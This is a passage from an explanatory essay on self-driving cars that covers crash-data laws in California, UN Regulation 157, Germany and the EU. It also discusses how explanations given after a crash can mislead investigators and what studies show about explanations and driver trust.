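California goes further. To deploy self-driving cars there, a manufacturer must certify that the cars store sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, and it must keep the data for three years. Thirty seconds is more than enough to record a car's approach to a moose. But the law covers collisions with a vehicle, an object or a person, so a company might dispute whether hitting a dog counts. The law also requires only the sensor data, not the boxes, labels or forecasts that the software derived from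 it.

In Europe, UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive on motorways while the driver looks away. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds before it starts to stop. If a collision is imminent, the car itself must react. The regulation also requires a record of when the system was on, when it asked the driver to take over, and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. If a car hit a moose, an investigator could tell from this record whether the driver or the system was in charge, but not whether the system had detected the animal.

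Germany's 2021 law on driverless vehicles requires the keeper of the vehicle to store data such as speed, acceleration, position, weather and software status for accidents, near-accidents and unplanned swerves. Data on near-accidents is useful for studying animals, because near misses are more common than collisions. However, the list of required data does not explicitly include detected objects, and a car that passes a moose without detecting it cannot record the near miss.

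None of these rules gives a passenger the right to be told why a car braked. The EU's AI Act includes a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, but it leaves vehicles mostly to separate vehicle-approval laws. Omeiza and colleagues cite Article 12 of the General Data Protection Regulation, Europe's privacy law, as a reason for cars to provide explanations. But that article is about telling people clearly how a company uses their personal data, which has little to do with explaining why a car braked.

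The EU's new product liability directive comes closer to a legal demand for explanation. It covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. If an injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence in an understandable form. If the manufacturer refuses, the court may presume that the product is defective. This gives companies a reason to keep records that they can explain.

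### Why a later explanation can mislead

After a crash, a company can run an explanation method on the stored data and produce a convincing account of what went wrong. For example, if a saliency map marks the dark trees behind a moose, the company may conclude that poor contrast hid the animal. To check this, an investigator would also need maps of frames where the detector found a moose, including frames the company did not choose.

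An explanation can also be plausible but wrong about which system acted. The backup system stopped the car for the cyclist on Motional's track, but someone who knew only that the car had stopped could reasonably have written that the planner gave way. Similarly, if a car fails to brake for a moose, an account based on the planner alone could leave out a backup system that should have braked and didn't.

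The software may also have changed since the crash. If the company uses a newer version to explain the failure, the explanation describes a different network from the one that was driving the car. Even with the right version, a language model that writes the explanation afterwards can give a plausible but wrong reason, as in the captions from the study by Zarei and colleagues.

Investigators can guard against this by running counterfactual tests on the recording, whose results don't depend on how persuasive the original explanation sounded. If they edit the moose out and the planned path stays the same, the moose had no influence on that path. If they restore the moose and add the box the detector failed to draw, and the planner then brakes, the fault lies in detection.

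### Safety or trust

The CW-Net studies support the claim that an explanation can help a driver predict the car's next failure by revealing a weakness, and the cyclist case offers one example of a driver becoming more careful. It is reasonable to expect that drivers would then intervene sooner and that fewer people or animals would get hurt, but there is no comparable evidence for either step. Explanations may improve safety more directly by helping engineers, who can fix a fault found on a test track before the public uses the car. The traffic cone case shows how an explanation can speed up the search for such faults.

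The evidence that explanations change trust is stronger. In *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman and Kirsh, 2024), 232 people experienced simulated drives with accurate or faulty explanations. Although the driving was identical, people who heard wrong explanations felt less comfortable relying on the car and rated its driving ability lower. More serious errors and more dangerous situations increased the effect.

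In *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), which appears to report the same experiment, average comfort fell from 4.59 with accurate explanations to 3.48 with a low level of error and 2.71 with a high one. The average preference for relying on the car, a yes-or-no choice converted to a scale from 1 to 10, fell from 3.65 to 2.43 and then 1.60. If "no" counted as 1 and "yes" as 10, about 29, 16 and 7 per cent of the answers were "yes".

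The drop in trust was reasonable, though critics could take the result as proof that explanations affect only feelings. Participants could not know that the researchers had kept the driving the same. When a car labels a moose as a cow, its detector has made a mistake, even if the car stops in time. On a real road, a series of such mistakes would be a fair reason to expect worse driving later.

Accurate explanations may carry the greater risk for someone who still has to supervise the car. An owner whose display has correctly named twenty deer may stop watching the verge and miss one that the display doesn't show. This is an inference, because neither the Oxford study nor Kaufman and Kirsh's compared drives with and without explanations or measured how well people watched the road. In the cyclist case, the explanation made the test safer by giving the driver a reason to trust the car less.
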